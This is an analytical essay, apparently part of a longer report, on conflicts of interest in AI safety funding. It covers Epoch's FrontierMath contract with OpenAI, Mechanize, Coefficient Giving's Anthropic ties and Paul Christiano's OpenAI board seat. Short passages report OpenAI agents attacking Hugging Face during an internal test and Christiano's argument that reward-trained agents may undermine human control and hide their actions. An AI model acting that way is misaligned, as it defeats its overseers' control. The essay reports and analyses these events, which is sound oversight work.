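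That reply was reasonable for the largest companies, but it is less convincing for outside investors, who know less about AI and now pay Epoch for advice. In 2025 Sequoia commissioned research from Epoch on how reinforcement learning improves with scale. An investor is unlikely to pay for such research unless it could affect a decision, though that decision might be to avoid a bad investment.

### The FrontierMath contract

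FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems that can take specialists hours or days to solve. More than 60 mathematicians helped write them. When *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark, no leading model could solve more than 2% of the problems. OpenAI's involvement in the benchmark became public in stages.

| Date | What became public |
|---|---|
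| 7–8 November 2024 | Epoch released the paper and announcement without mentioning OpenAI |
| 20 December 2024 | Epoch thanked OpenAI for its "support" in the paper's fifth version, hours before OpenAI announced its o3 model |
| January 2025 | A contractor complained on LessWrong, and Epoch apologised and explained who owned the problems |
| June 2025 | Epoch published rules for future benchmarks |

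OpenAI said o3 had solved about 25% of the FrontierMath problems, which made the model look like a huge advance. Few people knew that OpenAI had commissioned the test and had most of the answers. *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) reports that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, used those words to describe how OpenAI presented the result.

Epoch set out the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned all of them. It could see every problem and every solution, except for a set of 50 solutions that Epoch was still preparing to hold back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it could not show the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

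Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. This explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI publicly, but not why so many contributors knew nothing about the sponsor. Epoch acknowledged that the contract allowed it to tell them that the sponsor was an AI company.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the contributors' confidentiality agreements covered only the problems. Most contributors apparently believed that only Epoch would use their work. Carina Hong, a mathematics student at Stanford, said six contributors had told her they would have reconsidered taking part if they had known about OpenAI's access. Some may also have accepted lower pay because they thought they were helping an independent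 nonprofit.

Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised on the forum and wrote that Epoch should have made openness with its contributors a condition of the deal. He also said that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems. This alarmed readers, and several noted that the promise, as he described it, did not rule out using the problems to choose between versions of a model. An OpenAI employee later wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3 at all. The company had little time to do so, since the problems were only a few months old.

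The 50 withheld solutions offered less protection than Epoch first suggested. Besiroglu described them as a safeguard that let Epoch check scores independently, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said the set was still in development and that Epoch had not yet verified the o3 result. Even a finished set would give imprecise results. By the formula above, a model that can solve 25% of the problems could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37%. Epoch could use the set to detect gross cheating but might well miss an unfair advantage of five or ten points.

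### Did OpenAI need Epoch?

OpenAI could have hired mathematicians to write problems itself. One forum user estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make, a small amount for OpenAI by 2024, so OpenAI would probably have obtained a similar test without Epoch. But Epoch could supply the trust of mathematicians who might have refused to work for OpenAI and the credibility of a test that seemed independent, both of which OpenAI would have found harder to buy.

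One defender of FrontierMath thought it did more good by informing the world about AI than harm by speeding it up. This is plausible, because governments and the public had few other ways to tell how quickly AI was improving at difficult reasoning. But Epoch could have provided most of this benefit by keeping the problems private and publishing the scores. The defence therefore justifies building the benchmark better than it justifies giving the problems to OpenAI.

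### New rules and later benchmarks

In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its FrontierMath results. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, tell every contributor who was paying and name the funders at release. Epoch could provide equal access by publishing a benchmark or offering any company access for a fee.

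The new rules did not cover the next part of FrontierMath. In the same post, Sevilla said that OpenAI would also be the only company with access to Tier 4, a forthcoming set of 50 harder problems. Epoch did not break its promise, because it had agreed to this before it adopted the rules and Sevilla disclosed it in advance. But access remained unequal for the hardest problems, where a record score would impress people most.

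Epoch has found a fairer way to test other companies' systems on these problems. For *AI co-mathematician* (2026), Epoch tested a Google system on Tier 4 by entering the problems and collecting the answers itself. The developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, a record at the time. Blind testing protects the score, but it did not give Google OpenAI's ability to use the problems during development.

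Epoch has clearly improved its disclosure of funders. It now names Schmidt Sciences as the funder of a pilot for a new benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, and OpenAI as the client for the benchmark's "verifier" in 2026. The problems are unsolved, so no company can obtain the solutions in advance. However, a company that could check answers automatically could test its models as often as it liked. Epoch does not say on its funders page whether other companies can use the verifier on the same terms. It gives the size of most donations there but not the value of its contracts with AI companies.

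### The founding of Mechanize

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two Epoch researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize. They planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents could practise whole jobs, such as managing a long software project. An agent would attempt a task, an automatic check would score the result, and training would reinforce whatever had worked. Their stated aim was to "enable the full automation of the economy". Dyos (2025) reports in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that the company took its potential market to be the world's total wages, about $60 trillion a year. It planned to begin with office work.

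The founders think faster AI progress is good because they expect full automation to produce enormous growth, higher living standards and goods nobody can yet imagine. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* (2025) quotes Besiroglu as wanting full automation to happen "as fast as possible". He told reporters that wages could rise, because people would be more valuable in jobs that complement AI, and that if wages fell, people would still have rents, dividends and welfare payments. The second argument is weak for people who own little property, because they would depend entirely on the government's willingness to pay.

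People worried about AI reacted fiercely. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor. In *Jeroen W's Shortform*, a forum user feared "another situation like Anthropic", in which people with ties to effective altruism start a company that makes AI more capable. Habryka said the news came close to confirming that Epoch's research had contributed directly to work on frontier capabilities.

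Some evidence supports Habryka's suspicion. While still at Epoch AI, Mechanize's founders argued in Epoch's newsletter that most of AI's value would come from broad automation, which became the idea behind their company. Epoch also ran pilot benchmarks for software engineering and remote work, close to what Mechanize set out to build. Epoch has not said whether Mechanize used any of this material, only that it might negotiate a fair price with former staff who wanted to make money from work they had done there.

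The two organisations remained connected after the departures. Epoch publicly wished the founders well, and its website says Besiroglu is still one of its research advisers. According to All Global News' *AI Startup Aims to Replace Human Workers*, the investors in Mechanize include Nat Friedman, who also paid for a pilot of FrontierMath, and Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed Karnofsky about the OpenAI grant.

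Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who strongly disagrees with Mechanize's founders, wrote in *You Better Mechanize* that he could now see why they had started the company, given what they believed. They thought AGI was relatively far off and expected the problems it raised to be easy to solve. Other commenters doubted that the company would matter much, because many startups announce huge ambitions and then fail. But even if Mechanize didn't automate the economy, it could still speed up AI development if the largest AI companies found its training environments useful.

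### Was Epoch ever committed to slowing AI?

Much of the anger came from people who thought of Epoch as a safety organisation, a view its founding documents only partly support. In 2022 Epoch said its mission was to work out when and how transformative AI would arrive, so that grantmakers, governments and researchers could plan for it. In its *2022 impact report*, it said it wanted to enable better governance and study the "levers" that influence AI progress. Epoch did not promise in either document to slow AI down or to avoid speeding it up.

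In 2025 Epoch AI called itself "decidedly neutral" on whether advancing AI would benefit society. It said it would continue to take on projects that sped AI up or slowed it down, as long as their main purpose was to improve public understanding. Sevilla favours faster development on balance, although he says his staff hold a range of views. In a debate about Mechanize, he wrote that he would not accept a hundred-year delay even if it cut the risk of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, since nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. He said he did not expect anyone to face such a choice.

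Sevilla also said that he had grown more sceptical about AI risk as he learned more. That is an honest reason to change position, but the change mattered to donors. Epoch had raised money on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2023 to cover its work until September 2025, and one commenter asked whether an organisation whose views had changed should return unspent grants. A refund would be hard to justify, since Epoch had delivered the data and forecasts that its donors paid for. However, in 2022 an Epoch team member had told forum readers that the organisation sometimes withheld work because of possible harm. If neutrality replaced that practice, Epoch should have told donors before Mechanize made it an issue.

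### Does a funder answer for its grantees' former staff?

Open Philanthropy funded Epoch, which paid Mechanize's founders while they developed their views and skills. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy funded Mechanize itself, though some critics have written as if it did. Open Philanthropy could hardly have stopped the founders from leaving Epoch, and it would be unfair to hold a funder responsible for everything its grantees' staff do later.

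But funders often claim credit for this kind of effect. Berger praised MATS for the safety jobs its alumni went on to take. Another of Epoch's founders, Marius Hobbhahn, left to start Apollo Research, a safety organisation that studies whether AI systems scheme against their developers. A funder that counts Apollo as an indirect benefit of supporting Epoch should also count Mechanize as an indirect harm. MATS is a less exact comparison because, unlike Epoch, it exists to prepare people for careers in safety.

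It is fairer to judge the funder on what it could have foreseen and what it did afterwards. The founders had publicly expressed doubts about AI risk well before they left, so a funder that cared about this could have asked them about it. It could also have set terms in advance for commercial use of the work its grants paid for. Neither step would have required it to control what Epoch published or where Epoch's staff worked next.

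Neither Open Philanthropy nor Coefficient Giving appears to have commented publicly on Mechanize or the FrontierMath contract. A forum comment from Open Philanthropy's side, one of the few relevant remarks, cites Epoch as an example of "basic knowledge production", as opposed to advocacy. This fits Epoch's description of its work. The comment also suggests that the funder wanted information more than a particular effect on the speed of AI development. If so, Epoch's neutrality did not breach its understanding with the funder.

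Judging by its grants, Coefficient seems to have remained satisfied with Epoch. Two months after Besiroglu's apology, it gave Epoch $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, and in 2026 its grants to Epoch came to $26.1 million. There are good reasons to fund Epoch, since people on every side of the AI debate use its data. But Coefficient has not publicly explained how it weighed those reasons against the two controversies.

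### Epoch's record and its funders'

Epoch at first failed badly on disclosure. It did not name OpenAI until six weeks after the launch, and it explained the ownership and access only after a contractor complained. It has since become more open than most of the organisations discussed so far, and it was much quicker than most to admit a specific error and adopt rules to prevent another. Those rules have clearly improved its disclosure of sponsors, but OpenAI kept its special access to Tier 4.

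Epoch is weakest in accounting for its own influence. It acknowledges that its projects may advance AI, but it published no estimate of FrontierMath's likely effect beforehand and has not assessed the effect since. Epoch is unusually well placed to try because it specialises in measuring AI progress. It could ask companies how they used the benchmark during development and publish their answers, including any refusals.

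Coefficient, Epoch's main funder, disclosed the grants and their general purpose but has said almost nothing about the results. It could publish a short explanation of the $22.7 million grant, covering what it learned from FrontierMath and Mechanize and whether it now sets conditions on access to benchmarks or commercial use of Epoch's work.

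## Coefficient Giving and money from Anthropic

Coefficient Giving, Epoch's main funder, has close ties to Anthropic, one of the companies that Epoch measures. Karnofsky, who co-founded the fund, is married to Anthropic's president and now works for the company. The couple who provide most of the fund's money were early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic's other shareholders may become some of Coefficient's largest new donors, since many of them became rich on paper when the company went public in November 2026. Coefficient also funds groups that check AI companies' work, and critics fear that those groups will be too lenient with Anthropic.

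### Karnofsky's marriage and his move

Before he joined Anthropic, Karnofsky disclosed his marriage to Daniela Amodei on the Effective Altruism Forum. He wrote that she had made a legally non-binding pledge to give 80% of her Anthropic shares to charity, but had not pledged any of her OpenAI shares. He said he regularly opened meetings by mentioning this conflict of interest. At the time he was giving informal advice on safety standards for AI companies, and he thought the conflict might eventually force him to stay out of that area.

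After leaving Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky spent some time at the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank. According to the Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky*, his writing there dealt with the thinking behind AI companies' voluntary safety commitments, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on that policy. The company did not announce the appointment, but a spokesperson confirmed it a month later (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*). He reported to Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, rather than to his wife, Daniela Amodei, or her brother, Dario.

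Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Karnofsky led the work on the policy's third version, in which Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Transformer covers AI policy and discloses that Coefficient is its main funder. Karnofsky has said that almost everything he advocates would, if anything, lower the value of his family's shares, though he didn't expect everyone to find this reassuring. His claim is plausible for strict safety rules but harder to believe of the third version, because a company that no longer has to pause is probably worth more to its shareholders.

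Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that Daniela Amodei's holding of about 241 million shares includes some 264,500 options and share awards that belong to her husband, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (2026). At the last private price of $58.90 a share, his part was worth at most $16 million, roughly a thousandth of the total. His own pay in shares therefore adds almost nothing to the conflict of interest that his marriage had already created.

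Karnofsky no longer decides on Coefficient's grants, so the conflict of interest now mostly affects his former colleagues. They may have to judge a proposal from a group whose findings could embarrass his employer and make his family poorer.

### Coefficient's search for other donors

When Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, it reorganised its work into separate funds, open to outside donors, for subjects such as AI safety, global health and animal welfare. On its website, it seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. It told Transformer that it was "increasingly working with donors beyond Good Ventures" and had raised over $300 million from them in recent years for global health and wellbeing.

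There is a good argument for this change. A month before it changed its name, the organisation admitted in a post that it held "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, and it asked other funders to correct its blind spots. But the same staff still choose the grants when donors give through Coefficient, so these donors add money but little independent judgement.

Coefficient committed $351 million to AI safety in 2025 and forecasts more than $1 billion for 2026. This money still comes mostly from Moskovitz and Tuna, but the prospect of new donors is already affecting Coefficient's plans. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, an Associated Press story published by KSL, Coefficient raised its GiveWell commitment to $1 billion in July partly because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Berger was more cautious about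 how much his own organisation would receive, telling Smith in September that he had "basically no idea" what to expect because Anthropic's donors would each decide individually.

A spokesperson told the New York Times that Moskovitz and Tuna had moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. They did not disclose which nonprofit, so outsiders can't tell whether Coefficient advises it, or how much of the money for AI safety now depends on Anthropic's share price.

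### What the founders and staff may give

All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their holdings. Estimates of the pledges' value have changed quickly. Transformer used a company valuation from February, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) used the last private share price, and the Associated Press used the initial public offering price.

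| Date of estimate | Basis | Value of the founders' pledges |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | $380 billion valuation | $37.8 billion |
| October 2026 | $58.90 a share | Nearly $80 billion |
| November 2026 | $1.5 trillion valuation | $112 billion |

The pledges roughly tripled in value in eight months without anyone promising more. An estimate of this kind multiplies four numbers:

expected gift = stake × valuation × share pledged × likelihood of giving

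Anthropic did not publish its total number of shares in the filing, but Lichtenberg worked it out. The company had put 846.8 million shares into a new charitable fund and said these were 5% of the total, which implies about 16.9 billion shares. Each founder's 240 million or so is therefore about 1.4%. For one founder, with a 70% chance of keeping the promise, the result is:

1.4% × $1,500 billion × 80% × 70% = $11.8 billion

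For all seven founders, the result is about $82 billion. The last factor, 70%, is only an illustration. Published estimates usually leave it out, which amounts to assuming that every founder will give in full. Without it, this method gives $118 billion, close to the Associated Press figure.

Only part of the money would go to AI safety, and the founders may well prefer other causes, such as malaria prevention. If a tenth went to AI safety, spread over ten years, they would add about $820 million a year, not far below what Coefficient expects to commit to the field in 2026.

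The last factor deserves more attention than it gets, because Anthropic's filing describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the listing, or 1.4% of their holding, so nearly all of their wealth still depends on the company. Dario Amodei has already transferred 4.6 million shares to donor-advised funds, charitable accounts from which a donor recommends grants. He no longer owns those shares, but he still votes them. Together the founders will control 50.1% of Anthropic's votes through a separate company, and they could keep that control after giving away most of their wealth. Their donations would then reduce their financial interest in Anthropic much more than their responsibility for it.

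How much the staff will give is harder to predict. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and most of them can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The company matches their gifts of shares with its own. Canelakes, in *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026), puts the match at up to three to one, so a gift of $1 million could bring a charity $4 million. She also points out that the value of these gifts will depend on the share price.

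In the best-known forecast, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff together had about $370 billion for philanthropy. Spending 10% of this a year would come to $37 billion, which Berger rounded up to $40 billion. One forum commenter valued the OpenAI Foundation's stake at around $220 billion that spring, which would leave roughly $150 billion for Anthropic's founders and staff. That remainder is too uncertain to plan a budget around, because it combines two people's guesses about companies whose valuations change from month to month.

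### How donors could soften criticism

A forum essay from March 2026 describes how critics think this money might weaken oversight of Anthropic. Effective altruism persuaded many people that AI safety was one of the most important causes. Some of them joined AI companies, became wealthy from their shares, and now want to give to AI safety groups, including those that evaluate their employer.

Anthropic employees who donate can influence AI safety groups without demanding favourable reports. An employee who thinks Anthropic is handling the risks well will naturally prefer funding better tests of its models to funding a campaign to stop it from building them. If thousands of donors choose this way, groups that help Anthropic improve will grow while those that want it to stop will struggle. The author compares this to a drug company paying the institute that tests its drugs. Even if the drugs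 are good and the researchers honest, the institute will find it harder to say that a drug doesn't work.

Karnofsky has noticed a version of this problem. Under the third version of its policy, Anthropic recommends that companies have outside bodies review their safety claims, and those bodies must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky wrote on LessWrong that the company's employees "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might do the reviewing. A nonprofit that held no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

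Many AI safety groups already depend heavily on one funder. Ben Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated in early 2025 that over half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures through Open Philanthropy, and that many organisations received about 80% of their budget this way. Such a group would have to close or shrink drastically if the funder left. Redwood, which helped investigate OpenAI's agents, received $36.6 million from Coefficient in November 2025 for research that includes AI control, or ways to keep an AI system safe even if it tries to misbehave. If Anthropic's staff gave to such groups independently, the groups might become less dependent on Coefficient. If the staff gave through Coefficient, the dependence would remain and more of the money would come from Anthropic.

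TNW also warns that if AI shares crash, the budget for checking AI companies will fall too, perhaps just when financial pressure tempts the companies to take more risks. An endowment that had already sold its shares would avoid this, but the founders have sold very few.

Some people online have said that the fund gave $336 million to "Anthropic evaluators", which is probably wrong. The EA Crux Project's *Holden Karnofsky* profile lists that number as the fund's total giving to AI safety, of which evaluators received only a part. The figure is also out of date, since Coefficient committed more than that in 2025 alone.

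### Evidence on whether it happens

A safety group can refuse money linked to AI companies. METR told Transformer that it takes no donations from AI companies, their executives or "people we work directly with on major risk management decisions". It said it was usually stricter in practice and had turned down donations to protect its impartiality. The stated rule would still allow a gift from an ordinary Anthropic engineer, and it is unclear whether METR would accept Anthropic money that came through a fund with many donors.

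Other groups have made different choices. Epoch has AI companies as paying clients. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy in March on donations from those companies' staff. METR's example does not disprove the critics' theory, because a group that refuses the money may grow more slowly than one that accepts it. The forum essay predicts that METR will be at this disadvantage unless it finds large amounts of funding from government or other sources outside the industry.

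Tallinn is better evidence against the theory. He led Anthropic's first funding round and has presumably gained enormously from his shares, yet he pays for attempts to restrain the industry. His priorities for SFF include speed limits on AI, liability laws, veto committees and off-switches. But he is an unusual case, because he had doubts about such companies from the start and does not work at one.

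The behaviour of Anthropic's staff is weaker evidence. By March they had given $401,250 to the campaigns of four politicians, including Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, whom supporters regard as champions of AI safety. That suggests they don't oppose all regulation. But Anthropic itself had given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules, so the staff donations don't show that they would fund work their employer dislikes.

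Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The refusal alone is weak evidence of that motive, since a funder with no financial ties to Anthropic might also consider a campaign for a pause ineffective or politically risky. A better test would be to compare funding for several groups that want binding limits on AI with funding for similar groups that don't.

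Muehlhauser led Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team and left Anthropic's board in 2024. Late that year, he posted a note to correct misconceptions about the fund's grants for reducing catastrophic risks, especially from AI. He followed it with examples of the fund's staff and grantees publicly criticising frontier AI companies. When a reader questioned some of the names, he admitted that the list wrongly included two journalists whose publication the fund had never supported. The remaining examples show that people could criticise the companies and still receive grants. But they were a convenience sample, so they can't show how often fear of losing money kept others quiet.

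In the discussion under his note, readers asked whether Good Ventures was unwilling to fund right-of-centre policy work, and he replied that it had ruled out some kinds. He said his team could find other donors for such work, and that good projects were scarcer than money. But a group applying for a grant would have wanted to know about this limit beforehand. Anthropic's shareholders could create similar limits at Coefficient, and outsiders might again learn of them only by asking.

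The forum essay concedes that money from other sources could dilute Anthropic's. Governments have set up AI safety institutes, and older foundations such as Hewlett, MacArthur and Sloan have started to fund the field. The institutes may be weaker than they look, since Berger told Smith that they have had trouble keeping staff. Coefficient has rules on conflicts of interest, which the essay's author had wondered about.

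To make the theory testable, the author predicts that within five years more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits will come from Anthropic shares. The forecasts in the first section's table add up to about $1.8 billion for 2026, with some double-counting. If that total stayed the same, Anthropic's donors would reach 40% by giving $1.2 billion a year, because 1.2 / (1.2 + 1.8) = 0.4. That is about 1% of the founders' pledges, so the prediction about money could easily come true.

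That would show dependence but not bias. The more important prediction is that groups calling for binding limits on AI will grow more slowly than the rest of the field. It is too early to check this prediction because most of the staff's shares are still locked up.

### Coefficient's rules on conflicts of interest

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* is a public summary of its internal rules. Everyone who investigates or recommends grants must keep a list of relationships and financial interests that might cause a conflict, and update it at least once a year. The list includes relatives, partners, close friends, mentors and former employers. A close friend of Karnofsky's who handled grants to evaluators of Anthropic would presumably have to list him.

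The legal team then consults the organisation's leaders and recommends a remedy. It may tell the grant's other approvers about the conflict, ask for an independent reviewer or require the investigator to withdraw altogether. Coefficient bars staff from trading shares in companies on a restricted list, and may treat a failure to disclose a conflict as a performance issue.

These rules are sensible and more detailed than any found in the earlier cases. Their main weakness is that outsiders can't see how Coefficient applies them. The disclosure lists are internal, and the summary doesn't name any restricted companies. Public grant entries, such as the two-sentence entry for Redwood in 2022, don't record who withdrew from a decision. Coefficient could publish the number of recusals each year, or note them in the grants database, without revealing personal relationships.

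A second gap is that the public summary of the rules covers Coefficient's own team but not donors whose companies might lose money because of a grant. This mattered less when the fund had one main source of money and few people outside the field had heard of Anthropic. Coefficient will need a rule on donors' conflicts of interest if Anthropic's executives and staff become major donors.

In his interview with Smith, Berger said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He said Coefficient did not have the same personal stakes in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI that others had, tried to stay on good terms with everyone and shared notes with the OpenAI Foundation. This may be true of its staff, but he did not mention Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic stake or the family tie to Karnofsky. He also argued that companies should not regulate themselves. If those companies' shareholders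 provided most of the money for outside checks, philanthropy would be a less convincing alternative to self-regulation than he suggested.

None of the conflict rules, the grants database, Muehlhauser's note or Berger's interview addresses whether Coefficient's ties to Anthropic affect the speed of AI development. The ties could affect it through the choice of grantees, for example if money moved away from groups that want development to slow down and towards tests that help companies release models sooner. The nearest thing to a public position comes from Karnofsky, who by then worked for Anthropic. Transformer reports that he favoured getting companies to adopt a growing number of safety measures, as long as these "don't slow them down". Critics see this as motivated reasoning by someone with a large stake in the company. There is also a practical case for it, since companies adopt such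 measures more readily. But this position depends on the assumption that companies should avoid slowing down, and some of the groups seeking Coefficient's money think slowing down is the main thing companies should do.

Coefficient does reasonably well on disclosure but poorly on most of the other four parts of a public account. Karnofsky has been open about his marriage, and Anthropic's filing made the founders' holdings public, but the nonprofit that holds Moskovitz and Tuna's shares remains unnamed. Coefficient has not stated what harm it expects from relying on Anthropic's shareholders, although it acknowledges the wider danger of concentrated funding in its post about blind spots. It has said little about results beyond Berger's remark that its early bets on AI "have aged really well". He based this on how AI has progressed in the last couple of years, and did not discuss whether any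 of those bets had sped up that progress.

Coefficient has admitted no error in its dealings with Anthropic, but it and its donors seem to have become more careful. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their personal profit from the shares. Coefficient's rules now discourage staff from joining the boards of nonprofits, especially grantees, and suggest attending as observers instead. The contents list of the earlier version, Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)*, had no section on board seats. The advice would have applied to Karnofsky's seat at OpenAI in 2017, when it was a nonprofit and a grantee, but perhaps not to Muehlhauser's at Anthropic, which has always been a company.

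## Paul Christiano joins the OpenAI Foundation board

Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI while advising Open Philanthropy. In September 2026 he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and on the same day he published an estimate of the chance that people will soon lose control of AI.

### One seat, two boards

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, and a company it controls, OpenAI Group PBC (a public benefit corporation, meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose). The Foundation announced that Christiano would join its board and the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety at both organisations. He would be only a non-voting observer at the company. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) describes him as joining both boards, which overstates his formal power at the company.

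Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier AI models. In a note to its announcement, the Foundation said he would recuse himself in that role from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The second recusal keeps him from judging the models of OpenAI's competitors, but it also means the government loses the help of an experienced evaluator. The note covers only his government job, so it does not settle whether he would stay out of Foundation decisions that affect the Alignment Research Center, the research nonprofit he founded.

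The Foundation holds a special class of shares that lets it appoint and remove the company's directors, but the two boards have almost the same members. One forum reader counted nine people on both, including Altman and Bret Taylor, who chairs both. Until Christiano arrived, only Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who chairs the safety committee, sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

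The attorneys general of California and Delaware wanted more separation between the nonprofit's board and the company's. When they let OpenAI restructure in October 2025, they required it to appoint, within a year, a second director who would serve only on the nonprofit's board. Christiano's appointment appears to meet that requirement several weeks early. The Foundation's announcement did not mention the deadline, which makes the appointment look more voluntary than it was. Still, OpenAI could have met the requirement by appointing someone much less worried about AI.

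### The committee's powers

Under the agreement with California's attorney general, the safety committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back.

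Stopping a release would not have prevented OpenAI's most serious known incident, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test. The agreements also give the committee oversight of how OpenAI develops its models and a right to approve company actions on safety and security. But OpenAI has not published the contract that defines this right, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee could stop a dangerous test or training run.

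Shortly before Christiano's appointment, Not For Private Gain (2026), a watchdog run by staff of two advocacy groups, assessed OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments in the agreements. The watchdog is not neutral, since it considers the restructuring a major loss for the public, but it carefully separated what it could confirm from what it had to assume.

| Finding | Commitments | Examples |
|---|---|---|
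| Compliant | 5 | The nonprofit can appoint and remove directors; the committee can halt releases |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | The committee has a right to approve company actions |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers |
| Uncertain | 1 | The company has conflict-of-interest rules and independent board committees |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission in safety decisions; the nonprofit gets enough staff and resources; most company directors are independent |
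| Not yet due | 2 | A second nonprofit-only director; a yearly public report |

The table contains little proof that OpenAI broke its promises. It mainly shows that people outside OpenAI can check few of them. The watchdog's doubts about safety decisions come from the events before the Hugging Face attack. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity by its agents to a cybersecurity evaluation, but advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the server and resumed such evaluations three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee.

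The committee may also be short of staff and time. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it has staff of its own, and its members are part-time directors. Taylor testified in the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Christiano knows far more about alignment than most directors, but as a part-time member he can't follow the company's experiments from day to day, so he will depend on what its employees tell him.

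### Why Christiano says he joined

Christiano gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He believes a rapid acceleration in AI could soon lead to a catastrophic and irreversible loss of human control. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thinks OpenAI could reduce it significantly "if OpenAI rises to the occasion".

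His argument has two parts. The first is that if AI systems could do all AI research, every improvement would produce more and better artificial researchers, who would then find further improvements. Christiano thinks this loop might be strong enough to overcome limits on computing power and the growing difficulty of new discoveries. In that case, six months could bring more progress in algorithms than the past nine years or so. OpenAI has predicted that it might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano's forecast ranges from several months to several years.

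The second part concerns how companies train AI agents with reinforcement learning. An agent trained to get as much reward as possible might learn to undermine human control, gather resources and hide what it has done. Christiano had long thought this possible in theory, and he says recent incidents suggest it is more than a theoretical risk. If a company builds superintelligence without much better alignment, he expects humans to lose control of it permanently and thinks most people could die.

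In a footnote he puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He calls the figures subjective beliefs and says he has no model that produces precise or stable estimates. Taken together, they imply that he expects the danger to grow. If the chance of avoiding the catastrophe is 96% in the first year and 85% over all three, the chance of getting through the second and third years, having survived the first, is:

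0.85 / 0.96 = 88.5%

That corresponds to a risk of about 6% in each of those two years, compared with 4% in the first.

Automated research also makes the limits of the committee's power more serious, because a company could use an AI system to speed up its own research without releasing the system. If Christiano is right about where the danger lies, the committee's power over training and internal use matters at least as much as its power over releases. He did not discuss in the statement how far the committee's power extends beyond releases.

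Christiano wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that the world should judge all AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". This is a sensible standard, but he has limited control over how others use his name. The Foundation called him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate, and presented his appointment as strengthening its governance. Many people will presumably still read his appointment as an endorsement.

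Christiano's statement does not mention that he used to work at OpenAI. He warns of the dangers of training agents for reward but does not connect them to RLHF, which the Foundation lists among his achievements. The connection is loose, because much of today's training rewards agents for completing tasks rather than pleasing human judges. But he had already published an estimate of how much his earlier work sped up AI, and linking to it would have shown new readers that he had a history with the company he was about to oversee.

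### The non-disparagement agreement

One forum reader, who considers technical work at OpenAI unethical, thought Christiano's new role was defensible because he trusted Christiano to resign and explain why if he concluded that the company's oversight had failed. Another reader then pointed out that in 2021 Christiano had presumably signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, which forbids former staff from criticising the company, and that he had never said so publicly. The first reader took this as evidence against Christiano's willingness to speak up and asked him about it directly.

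Christiano replied that he had not addressed the matter publicly. He gave a timeline and "some root cause analysis" of his silence, which the reader found pretty reasonable. In answer to a further question, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard agreement.

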